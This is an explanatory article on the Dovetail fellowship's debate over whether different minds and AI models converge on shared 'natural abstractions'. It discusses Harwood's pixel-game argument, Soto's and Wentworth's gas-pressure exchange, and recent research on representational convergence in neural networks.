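The 2023 agenda included a rough timetable, in which Altair expected to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year and hoped for a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of his sixth. He had started at the beginning of 2022, so his third year ended shortly before March 2025, when he admitted in his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that he had not yet produced a result.

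He gives the same reason for the fellowship's lack of papers, and attributes it partly to his own skill and partly to the field, where three months is rarely enough to produce anything useful. But he says two of the fellows' posts contain original results, "though they are small". Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025), written during the fellowship, proves a version of Conant and Ashby's theorem for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to minimise the entropy of an output.

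Altair is not known to have said since then that he has a result of his own, and the agent structure problem has no known proof or disproof. The sixth year of his timetable ends in December 2027.

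## The debate in Altair's fellowship over shared concepts, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, Altair's fellows argued about whether different minds would come to share concepts. Alfred Harwood, who was sceptical, thought he had explained himself badly in conversation with Altair and the others, so he wrote *Abstractions are not Natural* to try again. He argues that when minds converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike, and that the world has little to do with it.

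### Harwood's four conditions

Harwood asks what would refute the hypothesis. He finds that two systems with different concepts would rarely be enough, because a defender can nearly always blame some other difference between them.

If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue, and a defender of the hypothesis will attribute this to their different senses. A Sentinel Islander, cut off from the rest of the world, has no concept of a laptop because he has never come across one. A tarantula wouldn't acquire the concept "Bulgaria" however much it was exposed to the country, because its brain isn't capable of forming it.

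Goals also affect which concepts are learned. Honeybees recognise the dance they use to share the location of nectar, while people needed years of study to understand it. Harwood thinks people learn this concept only if they set out to understand bees. But bees also differ from people in their senses and brains, so he invents a game in which only the goals differ.

The game has a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps the agent gets a score, and the board resets to a random pattern. Under goal A, the agent earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.

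An agent with plenty of memory could have a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. If training penalised long programs, the agent would more likely end up with two rules, one for flipping white pixels in the top half and one for flipping black pixels in the bottom half. This shorter program uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" instead of exact coordinates.

Under goal B, an agent earns a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood didn't train any agents, but he suspects that one with the same senses and the same limit on program length would now learn "rim" and "inner square", and wouldn't need the two halves.

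He concludes that two systems need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals to converge. If the hypothesis must include all these conditions, it no longer covers a very "wide variety" of minds. It comes close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that minds identical in every respect share concepts.

### Altair's suggestion, tested on the pixel game

In response to the point about goals, Altair suggested, in Harwood's paraphrase, that small changes to a system's utility function would change its abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in abstractions would require exponentially different utility functions. People could still invent a goal that called for bizarre concepts, but it would have to be contrived and complex. Harwood found the idea promising and knew of no work on it. He noted that it would need ways to measure the difference between two utility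 functions and between two sets of abstractions.

Harwood doesn't apply the suggestion to his own game. The calculation below is neither his nor Altair's, but readers can check it by hand because the game is small.

The simplest measure is the number of pixels for which two goals specify different colours. Goal A specifies 18 black pixels and goal B specifies 16, and 8 of these are black in both, so the goals differ on $(18-8)+(16-8)=18$ pixels out of 36. Eighteen one-pixel changes turn goal A into goal B, which is hardly an exponential difference, even though every concept has been replaced by the end. Reversing goal A, so that the top should be white and the bottom black, changes all 36 pixels but requires no new concepts.

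Description length is a better candidate:

| Change to goal A | Pixels that change | Information needed to specify the change | Concepts the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an exception of one pixel | 1 | $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits | The two halves and one exception |
| Make exceptions of nine arbitrary pixels | 9 | $\log_2 \binom{36}{9} \approx 26.5$ bits | The two halves and a long list |
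| Replace it with goal B | 18 | A short rule | Rim and inner square |
| Reverse the colours | 36 | About 1 bit | The two halves |

This measure handles the reversal correctly and supports the first half of Altair's suggestion, since a single exception takes little extra description and leaves the main concepts in place. It also gives a possible meaning to "exponentially", because each extra bit of description doubles the number of goals that can be specified. But goal B is still a problem, because it is about as simple as goal A and shares no concepts with it. Penalising complicated goals would rule out contrived ones without ensuring that simple ones share concepts.

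Something in the environment has to make them agree, and nothing on this board does. The pixels start at random and change only when the agent flips them, so they share no information for a natural latent to summarise.

Suppose instead that the board consists of four 3-by-3 blocks, and that all the pixels in a block start out the same colour. Describing the starting board now takes four bits instead of 36. Each block's colour is a natural latent over its nine pixels, because any one pixel reveals it and it determines the starting colours of all nine. An agent that could see only a few pixels at a time would have good reason to keep track of these four colours under either goal. It would still need "top half" or "rim" to represent what it wanted. In this version, the agents share the concepts that help them predict the board but differ on the ones that define their goals.

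A commenter on Harwood's post made the related point that halves and rims belong to the utility functions, so whether they count as natural depends on whether "nature" includes the agents. If both agents played on the same board, the agent with goal A would have to learn about the rim to predict what the other would do.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Another commenter defended the hypothesis more directly. Of Harwood's four conditions, they fully accepted only the one requiring the systems to live in mostly the same environment. In their view, the systems' senses can differ, but systems with very different senses need to be more capable before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

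The commenter said that constraints and goals don't have to be similar at all, and that a failure to converge across them is one of the standard ways the hypothesis could be falsified. This applies only if the goals and constraints reward fairly general abilities and the system actually acquires them. Harwood's agents have to do only one simple thing, so they don't test this version of the hypothesis.

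The commenter argues that concepts converge because reasoning that is both correct and efficient has to use natural abstractions. A system could instead simulate everything at the level of quantum physics, which would be accurate but might take exponentially more computing power. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but then it would make bad predictions. The commenter adds that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so weaker agents may each use a different part of the set, but they shouldn't have a continuous range of slightly different concepts.

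Harwood said this cleared up a lot. Elsewhere in the discussion he complained that people readily agreed that many systems don't converge, then moved on to another part of the hypothesis without counting this against it. He asked one of them what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. That question at least has an answer for the cost argument.

It is hard to decide which systems have general abilities. If an AI system did excellent work in many sciences using concepts that no human could follow, that should count against the hypothesis, but it couldn't if defenders took the strange concepts as proof that the system wasn't general enough. The efficiency argument also assumes that only one set of concepts is both efficient and correct, which nobody has proved.

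Harwood suggested avoiding this dispute by claiming that the world has an objective set of abstractions without claiming that most minds will use it. General relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity, but an agent whose goals need only Newton's mechanics might never learn it. Someone could then try to prove, as a selection theorem, that an agent can't achieve its goals any better than chance unless those goals can be stated in terms of the objective abstractions. Harwood asked whether anyone had tried to prove such a theorem, which would connect Wentworth's hypothesis to Altair's work on agent structure.

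### The pressure of a gas

Harwood had almost finished the post when he learned that Martín Soto's *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024) had already covered similar material. It records a conversation with Wentworth about whether natural abstractions depend on an agent's goals.

Soto used gas pressure as an example. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, but it seems useless to someone who cares only about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that without extremely precise measurements, nothing predicts the particle's later position better than pressure, volume and temperature do, so they are still the best summary even for someone with that goal.

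Soto replied that the precision of a measurement depends on the observer. An observer with different senses could tell different macrostates apart, and might need a different summary. Wentworth agreed. His concession makes natural abstractions relative to what an observer can detect, which is one of Harwood's conditions, but it doesn't make the summary of the gas depend on the observer's goals.

Soto then asked why Wentworth wasn't worried about an AI system that developed a goal involving tiny molecular patterns, and concepts to match. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He compared them to a board game in which the players don't learn how to win until late in the game. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information that will help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. An agent with such a goal would learn many natural abstractions in advance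 and pick up others when it needed them. It could also extend its senses, as people do with thermal cameras, so agents that began with different senses might end up able to detect much the same things. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument.

A commenter objected that being able to learn a concept is different from using it. Advanced concepts often build on layers of simpler ones, and an agent with limited time will learn only the concepts that serve its own goals. Two general agents could therefore each be able to learn everything the other knows and still think in mostly different concepts. This would be a serious obstacle to interpreting an AI system's internals, even if the hypothesis were true.

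### The gap between the theorems and convergence

In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) had already separated the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. They had confirmed their understanding of the work with Wentworth. His theorems are mostly about redundant information.

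The first hypothesis is that most minds draw on the same small pool of information, that the concepts they form from it are roughly discrete, that general minds can learn all of these concepts, and that the minds in question include humans and machine-learning models. Wentworth guessed at the time that the relevant class is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include brains and neural networks.

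Chan and colleagues use a rotating gear to show why discreteness needs its own argument. The gear's rotational velocity $\omega$ and temperature $T$ are both redundant, because one can estimate either from any small patch of the gear. But so is any mixture $a\omega + bT$, and varying $a$ and $b$ smoothly gives a continuous family of redundant quantities. Redundancy alone therefore can't explain why minds would track velocity and temperature separately.

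The natural latents theorem of 2025 doesn't solve this problem either, since it doesn't distinguish an agent that stores $\omega$ and $T$ from one that stores $\omega + T$ and $\omega - T$. An interpretability researcher looking for temperature in the second agent would have to know which two quantities to combine.

The review's other criticisms included the theory's dependence on how one divides the world into variables, its reliance on infinite limits, and the lack of major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth accepted much of this. He said that the representation of abstractions had been his main focus for the past month, and he later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The error bounds in the 2025 paper partly address the finite case.

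He was less worried about the choice of variables, because he thought the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up. One critic doubted this. Physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. This description is reasonable, but it mixes variables from all over the system.

Wentworth said he had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He also argued that it is hard to tell whether a test measures the right thing while the theory's details are unsettled. This is a fair reason for caution, but it means that most of the support for convergence has to come from research designed for other purposes.

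### Adragna's questions

Harwood stayed on good terms with the group despite his scepticism. Dovetail's 2025 call for applicants says that "Alfred and Alex" will lead the next fellowship, with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder.

Robert Adragna, a fellow in the winter 2025–26 cohort, took up the question of how to test the hypothesis. He asks what an empirical test would require, whether anybody could build a completely unbiased dataset of the world, and how natural abstractions can be universal if they also depend on observers and goals. He also asks whether a similar idea from deep learning, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is evidence for Wentworth's. These are questions for his project, and he is not known to have published answers.

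In a separate comment, Adragna points out that a dataset may contain far too many natural latents for any system to learn. In a collection of dogs, "dog" is a natural latent over all of them, but every subset also has its own shared properties, such as three legs and grey fur. Ten dogs form 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the number roughly doubles with each added dog. A theory of convergence must therefore predict which latents a system will learn.

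Some of these latents are less of a problem than they seem. If we group dogs by having three legs and grey fur, we learn nothing new from finding that they share those features. A breed is a more useful category because poodles have much in common besides the features used to identify them. This suggests ranking latents by how much they help an agent predict, though the ranking might then depend on what the agent wants to predict. Harwood's argument about goals began with this possibility.

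### Do AI models converge because of the world?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that large neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is true, it would be some of the best evidence for Wentworth's view. Recent work supports a weaker form of convergence but leaves its cause unclear.

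One difficulty is measuring how similar models' representations are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), from Maria Brbić's laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, reports that the width and depth of the networks affect common measures of similarity. After the researchers corrected for this, similarity in the overall arrangement of the models' representations largely stopped increasing with scale.

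Models still agreed about close neighbours after the correction. To measure such agreement, a researcher could take 1,000 captioned photographs. For each one, the researcher would list the ten other photographs that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, then count the matches between the two lists. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of the neighbours by chance. The EPFL team found significantly more agreement than chance between different kinds of model, and EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes consistent results across language, vision and video.

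Local agreement may matter more than global agreement for natural abstractions. Two models could both group spaniels together, and so share something like the concept, while placing them at different distances from teapots. But similar neighbourhoods don't show that either model has a separate internal variable for "spaniel", or that any such variable meets the conditions for a natural latent.

It is harder to explain why the models converge at all. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence but argues that the mathematics of Huh and colleagues supports a more modest conclusion. Their analysis shows models converging on a co-occurrence statistic, which measures how often things appear together in the process that generates the data. If people choose what to photograph and write about, the statistic reflects those choices as well as the world.

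Another of Altair's fellows, Margot, makes a similar case. *upcoming dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, which announced her talk in early 2026, summarises her view that shared human-scale training data and the built-in tendencies of neural networks explain the convergence better than the discovery of objective structure. She also argues that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, with no single underlying set of concepts for minds to converge on. That last step seems too strong, because Wentworth needs minds to agree about gases at the scale of gases, and they could do so even if no single theory covered every scale.

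Systems that didn't learn from human data are more informative. Chan and colleagues mention that researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, so the concepts can't have come from human games. But AlphaZero plays on the same board as people and has the same goal, so the result doesn't show whether agents with different goals would converge on the same concepts.

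The same review also cites work showing that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. These animals have very different brains and ways of life, which suggests that something about the visual world favours such detectors. However, an edge is far simpler than a concept like "tree", and some larger structures in the visual cortex appear only in certain species.

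Some evidence also counts against convergence, even under very favourable conditions. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on the same mathematical tasks learned different representations in different orders, despite having the same architecture and seeing the data in the same sequence. However, the networks were small and had to do only one narrow task.

Astronomy may offer a cleaner test. In *The Platonic Universe* (2026), Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compare how general-purpose AI models represent several kinds of astronomical data. They chose astronomy because a small set of known physical parameters describes galaxies well, so one can check whether the models' representations approach those parameters as well as one another. Human habits of speech and photography don't affect the galaxies, although people still decide where to point the telescopes and which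 wavelengths to record.
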